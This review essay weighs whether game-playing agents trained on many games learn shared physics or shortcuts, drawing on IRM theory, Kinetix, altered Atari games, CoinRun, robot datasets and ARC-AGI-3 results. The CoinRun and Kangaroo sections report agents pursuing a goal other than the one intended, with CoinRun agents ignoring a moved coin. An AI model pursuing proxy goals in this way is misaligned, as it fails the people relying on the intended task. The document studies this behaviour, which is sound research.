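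The threshold in the theorem is also slightly too low when the noise differs between games. Suppose a single spurious cue has mean $\pm1$ and variance 1 in one game, and mean $\pm4$ and variance 6 in another. The theorem implies that two games should be enough for one cue. But the mixture $2z_c + z_s$ has a best weight of 1.2 in both games, and it is right 91% of the time in the first and 97% in the second, against 84% for the physics alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude such cases with an extra condition on the variances, but that condition can't hold with exactly $d+1$ games. Unequal noise requires at least $d+2$ games, though one more game makes little difference when there are hundreds of cues.

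They also ran a simulation with six spurious features, which were right 99.8% of the time on familiar data, while the invariant features were right 71.9% of the time. When they reversed the spurious links, IRM trained on six or fewer environments usually failed as badly as ordinary training. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor, but only after careful tuning.

Fewer games are needed if the agent chooses among more than two actions. In the same kind of linear model, the method in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) needs $\lceil d/k\rceil + 1$ environments for $k$ classes and $d$ spurious cues. If each game is an environment and each action is a class, an agent with 16 actions and 1,000 spurious cues needs 64 games instead of about 1,000.

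### What ordinary training does with the cues

None of the loss functions used to train IPR, the agent in the thousand-game study, contains an invariance constraint. Like most training, IPR's training minimises the average loss over its data. How the agent uses a cue therefore depends on the cue's average link to outcomes across the games.

In the three games above, fitting $y$ by least squares to pooled data from A and B gives each cue 1.5 times the weight of the physics. Adding C cuts that ratio to 0.18. A fourth game with links of −2 and −2 would bring it to zero, because the links would cancel. So training on pooled data can remove shortcuts without any special method, but only if the links cancel, whereas IRM only needs them to differ. One more game like A would give the dark strip some weight again. A cue that points the same way in most games keeps its influence, and defenders of the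 shortcut explanation think some cues stay reliable however many games are added.

Several other assumptions of the theorem fit games poorly. It assumes unlimited data from each environment, but Zhang and colleagues recorded four minutes per game. It also assumes that the invariant feature has exactly the same link with the right action in every environment. The width of a gap doesn't meet this condition, since a jump that clears the gap under weak gravity may fall short under strong gravity. The agent would have to combine the width with the character's speed and the game's gravity to get an invariant feature. The theorem also requires the games to vary independently enough, which is doubtful because designers copy one another. If a hundred platform games share the same conventions, they may count as little more than one environment.

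The most serious problem is that $f$ isn't linear. The step from "there is a pit ahead" to the pixels on the screen involves shapes, textures and overlapping objects. For non-linear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one on almost all the training data but reverts to the spurious features in environments that are different enough. This predictor nearly satisfies the practical version of IRM, which replaces the constraint with a penalty. Only training environments that roughly cover the range of possible cues would rule it out, and then ordinary training should do about as well as IRM. The proof establishes that such predictors exist, not that training tends to find them, but it does mean that good results on many training games can't guarantee that an agent learned the mechanics.

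### Kinetix: many tasks, one physics engine

An experiment can avoid part of the problem by leaving out most of the cues. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generated tens of millions of random two-dimensional tasks in a single physics engine. Each task has circles and polygons, some connected by joints, and motors and thrusters that the agent controls. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the shapes, this may mean driving a car, swinging an arm or playing pinball.

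The researchers trained agents for five billion steps on randomly generated levels. They kept choosing levels that the current agent solved sometimes but not always, by ranking them on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Then they tested the agents without further training on 74 levels that people had designed by hand, in three sizes:

- On small levels, the agent solved most of the hand-made set.
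- On medium levels, it solved some, at a lower rate.
- On large levels, it improved slowly and unevenly. An agent that trained on unselected random levels of this size did worse than random actions.

In a separate test, they put a machine in the middle of a level with an unreachable target above it, and measured whether the agent steered the machine under the target. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, somewhat less well with a snake, and even less well with 2,000 random three-part bodies.

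The most suggestive result comes from a level called Car-Ramp, where a car must first back away from the target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and reliably after a little fine-tuning. A simple habit of moving green towards blue would fail here, so the agent may have learned something about momentum. But with a 5% success rate, it may instead just drive well and occasionally set off away from the target by mistake. Matthews and colleagues stress that general training rarely made an otherwise unsolved level solvable, doing so in only two of the 74 cases.

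Kinetix is good evidence that practice on many random tasks can produce control skills that work on new tasks with the same physics. It shows much less about what happens when appearance and controls change. In the main experiments, the agent received a list of the objects with their positions, velocities, masses and friction instead of a picture. In the notation of the first section, the renderer $\rho$ was the same in every level and revealed most of the state, so the agent never had to work out from unfamiliar art what was solid, heavy or dangerous.

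The action format was also fixed. Every motor could run forwards, backwards or not at all, and the list showed which shapes it connected, so the agent did not have to discover what its controls did, as an agent in a new console game must. The random generator could also, in principle, have produced the hand-made levels, so in the terms used earlier they were new levels of one very broad game.

Later work has mostly used Kinetix as a source of test levels. *DeepPHY* (2025) uses it to test vision-language models, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) has agents learn twenty of its levels one after another. *Vintix II* (2026) is more relevant because it splits named Kinetix levels into training and test sets. Its agent, which adapts to a task from context instead of by changing its weights, matched an expert on most of the training levels. On six test levels, it scored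 −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, where 0 is random play and 1 is expert play. A shared engine and action format evidently don't guarantee transfer.

### PhysEvolve: from rigid bodies to cloth and fluids

Another way to test for general physical knowledge is to train a model on one kind of material and test it on others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysEvolve*, trained a vision-language model on simulated scenes of rigid objects and then tested it on videos of cloth, rope, fluids and soft bodies. The model answers questions about videos rather than playing games, so it doesn't have to find a button, time a jump or recover from a mistake.

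The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, belongs to the same family as the policy in IPR. It helps to create its own training material:

1. It writes a program for a scene, for example with balls, walls and pits.
2. A physics simulator runs the scene. For some questions, it runs it again with certain objects removed.
3. The system turns the outcome into a multiple-choice question, such as which pit a ball would have fallen into without a particular wall.
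4. The model sees only the original video and picks an answer. Reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers and for scene programs that work and differ from earlier ones.

After 100 rounds, Hu and colleagues tested it on ContPhy, a set of questions about materials absent from its training. The last column is calculated from the percentages and the number of questions.

| Material | Questions | Before | After | Net change in correct answers |
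|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 450 | 48.0% | 47.1% | −4 |
| Fluid | 450 | 24.9% | 28.4% | +16 |
| Rope | 600 | 30.8% | 32.2% | +8 |
| Soft body | 450 | 46.7% | 52.9% | +28 |

Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model transfers causal principles to unseen materials. But the result for cloth is slightly worse, and the gain for rope is small enough to be due to chance, especially since they trained each version of the model only once.

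Two kinds of question account for 31 of the 48 additional correct answers. One asks where a ball would land if certain objects were gone, and the other asks what to remove so that a ball lands in a given pit. Accuracy on the 90 questions of the second kind rose from 20% to 44%. The training questions use almost the same wording, including the references to "other balls" and pits, so the model may have become better at this type of puzzle without learning much about soft materials. A version trained without the removal scenes lost nearly all of the gain on these questions, but it also had no practice with such questions, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from the physics in those scenes or from the practice.

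The results on real videos are mixed as well. On questions about flowing fluids, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 58.5%, but a simpler version of the training, with no removals, reached 60.5%. On questions about collisions, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.7%, even though collisions were one of the three kinds of scene in the training.

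## The case that shortcuts are enough

The argument from variety depends on shortcuts failing in new games more often than physical knowledge does. That is doubtful when the held-out games come from the same pool as the training games, as they do in the thousand-game study. If spikes are usually grey triangles in the training games, they are usually grey triangles in the held-out games too. Avoiding grey triangles then works in both, so a good score on the held-out games can't show whether the agent learned physics or only shortcuts.

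### A cue that holds in 85% of games

Suppose the floor in every platform game has dark and light strips. In 85% of games the dark strips are pits and the light ones are solid, and in the other 15% the reverse is true. Rocks roll across the floor and drop into the pits. An agent that understands falling can watch the rocks and jump correctly in every game. A shortcut agent ignores the rocks and jumps over the dark strips, because those were pits in most of its training games.

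Let $q$ be the probability that the shortcut agent has settled on "dark means pit". In a held-out game it is then right with probability

$$0.85\,q + 0.15\,(1-q) = 0.15 + 0.7\,q .$$

After one training game, $q$ is 0.85 and the agent is right 74.5% of the time. This rises to 81% after three games and almost 85%, its limit, after nine.

That is much too fast to explain a curve that still rises at several hundred games. But games contain many cues, and most of them are rare. Suppose success in each held-out game depends on a cue that occurs in only 1% of games and is right in 85% of those. If the agent has never met the cue, or has met it equally often with both meanings, it guesses. Its average scores are then:

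| Training games | Held-out games | Held-out games with the cue swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58% | 42% |
| 100 | 66% | 34% |
| 400 | 80% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 16% |

The scores in the middle column rise quickly and then level off, much as Zhang and colleagues found, although this agent has no knowledge of falling. Adding games only improves the agent's estimate of what the cue usually means. It doesn't weaken the cue, because the mix of games is the same at every $N$. If the games were simply drawn at random, the agreement would still average about 85%.

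For the last column, an experimenter swaps the two meanings of the cue in every held-out game and leaves the physics unchanged. The cue is now right in only 15% of games, so the shortcut agent gets worse at these games with more training. An agent that watches the rocks scores the same in both versions. Without the swapped games, it would be hard to tell the two agents apart, because an agent that understands falling may also plateau at 85% if it mistimes its jumps or presses the wrong button.

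The obvious objection is that an agent that is wrong in 15% of its training games could do better by watching the rocks. Whether it learns to do so depends on how much harder the rocks are to learn from than the colours, which would have to be tested.

### Altered Atari games

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by looking at its opponent's, without working out where the ball is going. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that agents can learn to use this shortcut.

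Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, broke this link by making the opponent's paddle stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, yet an agent trained with PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. A game ends at 21 points, so these margins correspond roughly to scores of 21–3 and 6–21. A DQN agent fell from 19 to −15. The problem had not been visible in maps of the screen areas that influence a PPO agent, because those maps highlight the ball as well as both paddles. However, an agent trained with another algorithm, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so training on Pong doesn't always produce this shortcut.

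The study covered 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers made the changes by overwriting values in memory during play. Some versions only change colours, while others remove enemies, freeze moving objects or rearrange a level. The researchers meant most versions to be no harder than the original games.

The six main agents were PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three variants of DQN. Each agent learned one game from 200 million frames, then played altered versions of it without further training. For comparison, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

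The table shows some of the scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
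| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

All six agents did worse overall on the altered versions. IMPALA lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other five agents generally lost more. The human average rose in 13 of the 15. It did not rise in Ms. Pac-Man or in Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars.

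There were exceptions among the agents too. PPO improved from 31 to 39 in a second version of Freeway with stopped cars, and DQN's score in Star Gunner roughly quadrupled when the flying enemies stood still. IMPALA's average over the altered versions stayed above expert human level.

It is less clear how much of this is about physics. The red ball in Breakout bounces just as the original does, so PPO's drop in score from 391 to 4 shows that it depended on appearance. But an agent could know how balls bounce and still fail to find a red one on the screen. Results from a differently built agent support this explanation. It received masks that mark the objects as plain shapes, and scored 259 in the original game and 256 with the red paddle and ball.

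In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her child, but the agents instead earned points by hitting enemies. Without enemies, they scored nothing. They had learned a different goal from the one the designers intended, which doesn't require any mistake about gravity or contact.

The Pong result is stronger evidence because the agents used a cue in place of a physical prediction of where the ball was heading. The full collection of altered games also includes versions that pull Breakout's ball downwards or make Pong's ball drift, but Blüml and colleagues left them out of this comparison.

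The comparison with humans favours the humans. They had 15 minutes to get used to the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. They always played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. The sample instruction page for Freeway tells the player that all cars have stopped, although the consent form mentions "unknown changes". The participants were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. In the original Pong they lost by 15 points on average, as badly as PPO did after the change.

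Even if we accept these results, people who believe that agents learn shared mechanics can reasonably reply that each of these agents learned only one game. In Pong the opponent always follows the ball, so nothing in training penalises an agent for watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. That habit would fail in Breakout, which has no opponent. The Atari study shows that a shortcut can produce a very high score, but not that an agent would still rely on it after training on a thousand games.

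### The coin at the end of the level

Variety in training only helps if it includes cases where the shortcut fails, and an older experiment shows that even a lot of variety may not. CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels, in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, found that agents trained on enough levels became nearly optimal across the game's levels. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so the agents could have succeeded by learning to reach that end rather than to seek the coin.

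Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the end. Only collecting the coin earned a reward. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

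The agent still picks up many coins because they lie in its way. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was heading for by making the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. Yet the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and these values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the two parts of the agent had learned different shortcuts, "move right" and "get to the wall", and neither involved the coin. IPR also relies on a learned estimate of future reward, so good play in familiar levels doesn't guarantee that its estimate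 tracks the right thing.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomising just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was also enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere in the level. In a maze game, however, an agent that had to find cheese relied on the cheese's usual location until that location varied over quite a large area.

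CoinRun shows that training on 100,000 varied levels can leave a shortcut in place if none of them contradicts it. The result is weaker evidence about physical knowledge, because the agent still jumped over obstacles after the coin had moved, and its mistake was about what to aim for.

### How often a cue has to fail

The 2% result also counts against the shortcut explanation. If agents can learn to look for the coin from one exception in fifty, they should soon stop relying on a cue that fails in 15% of games.

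Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied the threshold more closely. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which following the shortcut is costly, and let returns run from 0 to 1. An agent that follows the shortcut everywhere loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training rarely finds the best possible policy. If it may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, then it may stop at the shortcut whenever

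$$\alpha \le \varepsilon .$$

This shows only that training can end there. To find out when it does, they trained agents on three simple maze games and varied $\alpha$, the share of levels that broke the link between the shortcut and the goal, from 0.001% to 10%. The cheese was usually in a corner in one game and on a dish in another. In the third, agents tended to collect more keys than they needed to open the chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner and key games pursued the wrong goal until $\alpha$ reached about 10%, compared with 1% in the dish game.

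A cue that fails in 15% of games has a failure rate above all these thresholds, but the thresholds come from small mazes that agents can learn to solve almost perfectly. IPR's average utility on 200 games was only about half the human level, so its $\varepsilon$ may well be larger than 0.15. An agent that loses so much utility for other reasons could easily have a shortcut that loses it another 15%.

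The choice of training levels also mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that find levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when only 1% of levels broke the link. The strongest, which was given the best possible score for each level, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 broke it. So a few hundred games chosen to expose an agent's habits might teach it more than a thousand with the usual mix.

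### Exceptions that an agent can recognise

A cue might also survive in a large collection of games because the agent can learn to recognize the games where it fails. A CoinRun level with a moved coin looks much like any other, so an agent can't tell in advance that "move right" will fail. In a collection, a cue is likely to fail throughout a particular game, which has its own look. The agent can then learn that dark strips are pits except in the game with the purple sky. It makes no mistakes in training, so the 15% of exceptions give it no reason to watch the rocks. In a held-out game with an unfamiliar sky, it falls back on the usual rule and is right 85% of the time.

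Robotics provides some evidence that networks rely on shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 of the many datasets from different laboratories that make up Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes. When they told three robot-control networks trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs in only one of the smaller datasets. They propose that the networks use the background and camera angle to identify which dataset a scene seems to come from, and act on that instead of the instruction.

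They measure the strength of such a link by the *normalised mutual information* between what matters for the task, $u$, and what doesn't, $v$. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, it is

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety (entropy) of $u$ and $v$ within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has eight equally common tasks and eight equally common camera angles, each of the four terms is 3 bits, so $C = 12$ and the link is 0.25. With only one task and one angle per dataset, it is 1.

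The same calculation for $m$ datasets, with average entropies $\bar H_u$ and $\bar H_v$ within them, gives

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\log_2 m}{2\log_2 m + \bar H_u + \bar H_v}.$$

If each entropy is 3 bits, the link grows from 0.25 for two datasets to 0.77 for a thousand. So if each new game has its own look and rules, adding games makes appearance a better guide to the right action in training.

Real games do overlap. Falling and side-on pixel art each occur in hundreds of them, and Xing and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the link drops as the overlap grows. Much therefore depends on whether the same mechanics appear with many different looks, and the same looks with different mechanics, which the number of games doesn't settle. The robot result is only a partial parallel, because those networks learned by imitating demonstrations, which is one part of IPR's training, and 27 datasets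 are far fewer than a thousand games.

Narrow training also can't fully explain shortcuts in agents built on language models, because these models learn from an enormous range of text. *CausalGame* (2026) put such agents into games with hidden causal mechanisms and scored both their survival and their causal reasoning. In one group of scenarios, reasoning scores rose with survival, from 0.05 for failed runs to 0.42 for the best. In another group, only two runs reached the highest level of survival, and both got there by trial and error, scoring 0 on causal reasoning.

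## The case that many games mainly teach an agent to learn a new one quickly

An agent can use either physical knowledge or shortcuts on the first screen of a new game. But training on many games might give it very little it can use right away and instead make it learn faster. Its first jump in a new platform game would be a guess, but it would need only a few failed jumps, rather than hundreds, to learn how far the character travels.

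We write $a_N(k)$ for how well an agent trained on $N$ games predicts a mechanic of a new game after seeing it $k$ times in that game. If agents carry over physical knowledge or useful shortcuts, $a_N(0)$ should rise with $N$. If they mainly become faster learners, $a_N(0)$ should stay low as $N$ grows, while $a_N(10)$ and $a_N(100)$ rise. A score averaged over whole episodes mixes these values together. Onoda and colleagues separated them by testing world models on one occurrence of a mechanic at a time.

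### Sixty-nine mechanics in twenty games

They used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. In one game the keys move a character through a maze, and in another a click changes the colour of a tile. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what completes a level. The next level applies the same rules to a new layout.

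Onoda and colleagues went through 20 of the 25 games whose programs are public and found 69 mechanics that occur often enough to study. They also wrote code that logs which mechanics fired at each step of a recorded game and which cells each one changed. They used this test, called MechEval, to score world models on 279 recordings of people playing the first two levels. The models only predict the next frame and never choose an action, so poor exploration can't lower their scores.

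Accuracy over the whole frame would be useless here, because a model that simply copies the last frame gets 98.8% of the cells right. MechEval therefore counts only the cells that a mechanic changed. If mechanic $m$ changes the set of cells $C_m(t)$ at step $t$, the accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_m(t) = \frac{1}{|C_m(t)|}\sum_{g \in C_m(t)} \mathbf 1\big[\hat o_{t+1}(g) = o_{t+1}(g)\big],$$

where $\hat o_{t+1}(g)$ is the predicted colour of cell $g$ and $o_{t+1}(g)$ the actual one. Each occurrence of a mechanic is an *exposure*, numbered from 0. Averaging the accuracy at exposure $j$ over all recordings gives a point $\bar a_m(j)$ on the mechanic's learning curve. The *learning-curve area* is the average height of that curve so far:

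$$\text{LCA}_m@k = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\bar a_m(j).$$

The area is an average over the exposures with a visible change, so early mistakes keep counting against a model after it has learned the rule. A model that gets the first 26 exposures wrong and the next 75 right has an area of 74% at exposure 100.

### Pretraining and practice in the new game

Their own world model, WARC, is a fairly small transformer with 35 million parameters that predicts the next frame from the last three frames and actions. The researchers divided the 25 public games into three groups and pretrained one copy of WARC for each group, using recordings of human play from the other two. Each copy therefore learned from 16 or 17 games, none of which were among its test games.

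In a test game, WARC predicts each step before learning from it. After every step, it makes 20 small updates to its weights, using a mix of the latest steps and older ones from the same recording. This test-time training starts over with each recording.

To find out where the accuracy comes from, the researchers also tested a frozen copy, with pretraining but no updates, and a copy that started from random weights and was then updated. The table includes some of the other models they compared. The last column is the share of mechanics for which the area ended below 70%.

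| World model | Area at exposure 10 | Area at exposure 100 | Mechanics not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | 53.1% | 73.8% | 31.4% |
| WARC, frozen | 17.5% | 18.4% | 95.7% |
| WARC from scratch | 16.4% | 36.8% | 75.8% |
| DreamerV3, pretrained and updated | 22.2% | 27.1% | 98.6% |
| Lookup of similar earlier steps | 24.7% | 34.4% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.8, a language model, not updated | 31.1% | 46.7% | 73.9% |

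An untrained network without updates would get very few cells right. So if the benefits of pretraining and practice were additive, WARC would reach about 18.4 + 36.8 = 55%. It reached 73.8%, so practice in the new game helped a network much more if it had already trained on other games, as the fast-learning explanation predicts.

This view also predicts a low score at the start, and WARC got only 3.7% of the changed cells right before its first exposure to a mechanic. The frozen copy scored higher, at 18%, because its input includes the last three frames, so it can often continue a movement it has just seen.

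The 73.8% slightly overstates WARC's performance, because the median mechanic occurs only 30 times in a recording, and the points further along the curve come from the longer recordings. When the researchers computed the area for each recording separately, WARC scored 63.2%, the copy without pretraining 27.2% and the frozen copy 18.4%. The order is the same, and WARC still leads by a wide margin.

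A further test shows that WARC learned particular rules rather than just getting used to the look of a new game. The researchers removed every step involving 32 chosen mechanics from the update data, but kept the number of updates the same. WARC then did about as badly on those mechanics as the frozen copy, even though it had practiced on the rest of the game.

What it learned about a mechanic carried over to some new situations within the game. When a key moved an object from a position that was new in that recording, the area was 90%, compared with 96% for repeats of an earlier move. It was 71% for moves in a new direction and only 34% for clicks on new objects. The researchers had made new directions easier by adding rotated copies of each step to the training material and relabelling the movement keys to match, which assumes that those keys move things in four directions. Without the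 rotated copies, the gap between new directions and repeats was 35 points instead of 25.

It isn't clear what WARC got from the other games that made it learn faster, but part of it may simply be that most of the picture stays still. A network that has already learned this can use its updates to learn about the part that moves. The copy trained from scratch wrongly changed 1.15% of the cells that should have stayed the same, or about 47 per frame, which is nearly as many as really change. The pretrained copy wrongly changed about four per frame. WARC might have learned to leave these cells unchanged just as well from other kinds of moving pictures, so it would be useful to compare it with a network pretrained on something other than games.

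Whether this learning counts as fast also depends on the comparison. WARC learned half of the mechanics within 36 exposures, but only a fifth of them within ten. Onoda and colleagues point out that people can learn unfamiliar video games within minutes or a few hundred actions.

Better prediction helped with playing. The researchers combined WARC with a simple program that keeps a map of the screens it has visited and tries actions it hasn't tried there. On its own, this program cleared the first level within 1,000 actions in 30% of runs. It cleared the level in 32% of runs when the frozen WARC chose the actions whose predicted results looked newest, and in 46% when the updated WARC did. But updating helped in only five of the 20 games. It hurt in two and made no difference in the other 13.

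### From two training games to twenty

These results compare pretraining with no pretraining. The explanation also requires that agents learn a new game faster after training on more games. Onoda and colleagues tested this in a smaller study with a variant of WARC. They kept five games for testing and trained nine copies on data from the other 20. Five copies had all the recordings of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 20 games, and four had 1, 2, 4 or 8 recordings of each of the 20 games. Each larger set included the smaller ones. Every copy then practised on 1,000 steps of a test game, and the researchers measured its errors on other steps of that game.

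After this practice, the share of frames with at least one wrong cell fell with every increase in the number of training games, up to all 20. The error on changed cells fell much less, from 35.2% with two games to 31.5% with eight, and then levelled off. Beyond eight games, the copies got more frames entirely right without predicting a larger share of the changes correctly. Either they predicted fewer false changes in the other cells, or their mistakes were concentrated in fewer frames.

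Adding games helped more than adding recordings of the same games. Using more than two recordings per game brought little improvement. With about the same total number of recorded steps, a few recordings of all 20 games gave fewer faulty frames than many recordings of fewer games, except at the smallest size.

Before practising on the test games, no copy predicted more than 3% of the frames exactly, whether it had trained on two games or on twenty. This is consistent with the flat $a_N(0)$ expected under the fast-learning explanation, but a frame counts as right only if all 4,096 cells are right. Many games have a bar that shrinks as the player uses up moves, and a copy that predicted every movement correctly but could not predict the bar would fail on every frame in which the bar changed. Some knowledge could therefore have grown with the number of training games without raising this score.

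The researchers also acknowledge that they trained each copy only once and tested on only five games, which they had already used to tune the updates. The result doesn't apply directly to the thousand-game curve, because IPR's weights stayed fixed while it played its held-out games.

### NitroGen and thirty hours of practice

The games used to train NitroGen, the gamepad agent of Magne and colleagues, are closer than the twenty small puzzle games to the commercial games in which gravity and momentum matter. NitroGen learned by imitating players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, but the hours are very unevenly spread. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each, together more than a third of the total. Action role-playing games account for 35% of the hours and platform games for 18%.

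For their transfer test, the researchers left one game out of the pretraining and then fine-tuned the network on recordings of that game. They compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and had the same recordings and computing time. They did this for two games. The best-known result, a 52% improvement, is for fights in a 3D action role-playing game. The rest of the results are more modest:

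| Game and tasks | Relative improvement over training from scratch |
|---|---|
| Action role-playing game, fights | 52% |
| Action role-playing game, finding the way | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, tasks peculiar to the game | 5% |
| Action role-playing game, average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Dungeon game seen from above at an angle, average over different amounts of data | 10% |

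The improvements are relative, so 52% could mean a rise from 25% of fights won to 38%. The first three rows come from the low-data setting, which still used 30 hours of the new game, or over three million frames at 30 frames a second. An agent that needs this much data isn't learning a game's rules from a few observations.

It's also unclear whether NitroGen learned the new game faster or was already better at it when fine-tuning began, because Magne and colleagues give no score for a held-out game before fine-tuning. Suppose it won 38% of the fights after fine-tuning. If it had won 35% before seeing any of the game, nearly all of its advantage came from skills that carried over directly, but if it had won none, the pretraining mainly helped it learn. The paper does report scores for ten games without any fine-tuning, but they come from a network trained on the whole dataset.

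Shared habits explain the pattern across tasks at least as well as shared physics does. Combat and navigation, which are common in the training videos, improved the most, while tasks specific to the game hardly improved. The researchers think the dungeon game gained less because both its mechanics and its visual style are rarer in the training data, but their experiment can't separate the two causes.

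NitroGen's design limits how much physics could be involved, because it chooses its next 16 actions from a single frame. Adding past frames brought no benefit. A single frame rarely shows whether a character is rising or falling, so NitroGen can hardly have carried much tracking of momentum over to the new games.

### General-purpose models on ARC-AGI-3

Neither WARC nor NitroGen comes close to the quickest learners now available, which are general-purpose models. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By November, three companies had models above 97%. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, alongside those for ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles with coloured grids:

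| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
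| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |

The score measures how efficiently a model uses its actions. For each completed level, it is based on the number of actions people needed divided by the number the model needed. This ratio is squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. A model that finds the solution by trying everything therefore scores close to zero. WARC with its exploring program scored 0.52% on the 20 games of MechEval.

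The set-up in which a model plays greatly affects its score, and explains part of the steep rise since July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups for the same model. In the standard one, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7%. The other also kept its earlier reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories, and Astra's best score with it was 99.9%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's 100% also came from the second kind of set-up, whereas GPT-5.6's 7.8% came from the standard one.

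The difference between the two set-ups is evidence for the fast-learning explanation. Astra had the same weights in both, and so the same knowledge before the game began. Keeping more of what it had worked out during play was enough to raise its score from middling to almost perfect. It also learned quickly by human standards, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in the second set-up. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules and a plan in a compact shorthand that it had made up for the game.

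Zeng and colleagues got a similar effect without changing the model's weights. Their system has a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this system and 13% without it. When a game went badly, they ran it again with a higher reasoning setting and counted the better result, so the comparison is a little generous to the system.

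Even a smaller open model can do well with this kind of help. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that tests guesses about a game with short runs of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Its best version scored 75.56% with no training on the test games. Onoda and colleagues also tested a hosted version of the same model, but required it to write out each next frame without reasoning first. It got less than 1% of the changed cells right before its first exposure to a mechanic. The comparison is imperfect because Frieder compressed the model and trained some versions further, and because the two scores measure different things. Still, it suggests that a model can be poor at predicting frames but good at working out the rules once it starts playing.

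These models all count as zero-shot because their weights stay fixed during play. However, an agent with enough memory can still learn a lot as it plays, so a zero-shot score can partly reflect that learning.
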